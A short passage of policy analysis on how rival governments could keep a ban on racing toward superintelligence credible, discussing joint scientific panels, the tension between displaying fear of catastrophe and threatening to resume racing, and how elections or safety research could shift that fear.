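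Before any crisis, both governments could also ask a joint panel of scientists to estimate the danger. Each would then know roughly what the other's experts believed, and a later threat would look less like an excuse. The panel could not establish what the leaders themselves thought. It would have the most influence if both governments had already used its estimates to decide how much to spend and which projects to close.

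A government may threaten to resume racing if another country cheats on the ban. The more convincingly it shows that it expects a race to end in catastrophe, the less believable that threat becomes. It would need another response, such as sanctions or sabotage, and would have to prepare it before announcing how afraid it was.

Fear of extinction can also change during a ban. Safety research might persuade one government that it could control a superintelligence while its rival remained afraid. An election could replace a president who feared extinction with one who doubted the danger, and rivals might suddenly stop believing threats they had believed for years. Laws and standing military plans would make the change less abrupt, but a new leader who did not share the fear could still refuse to order retaliation.
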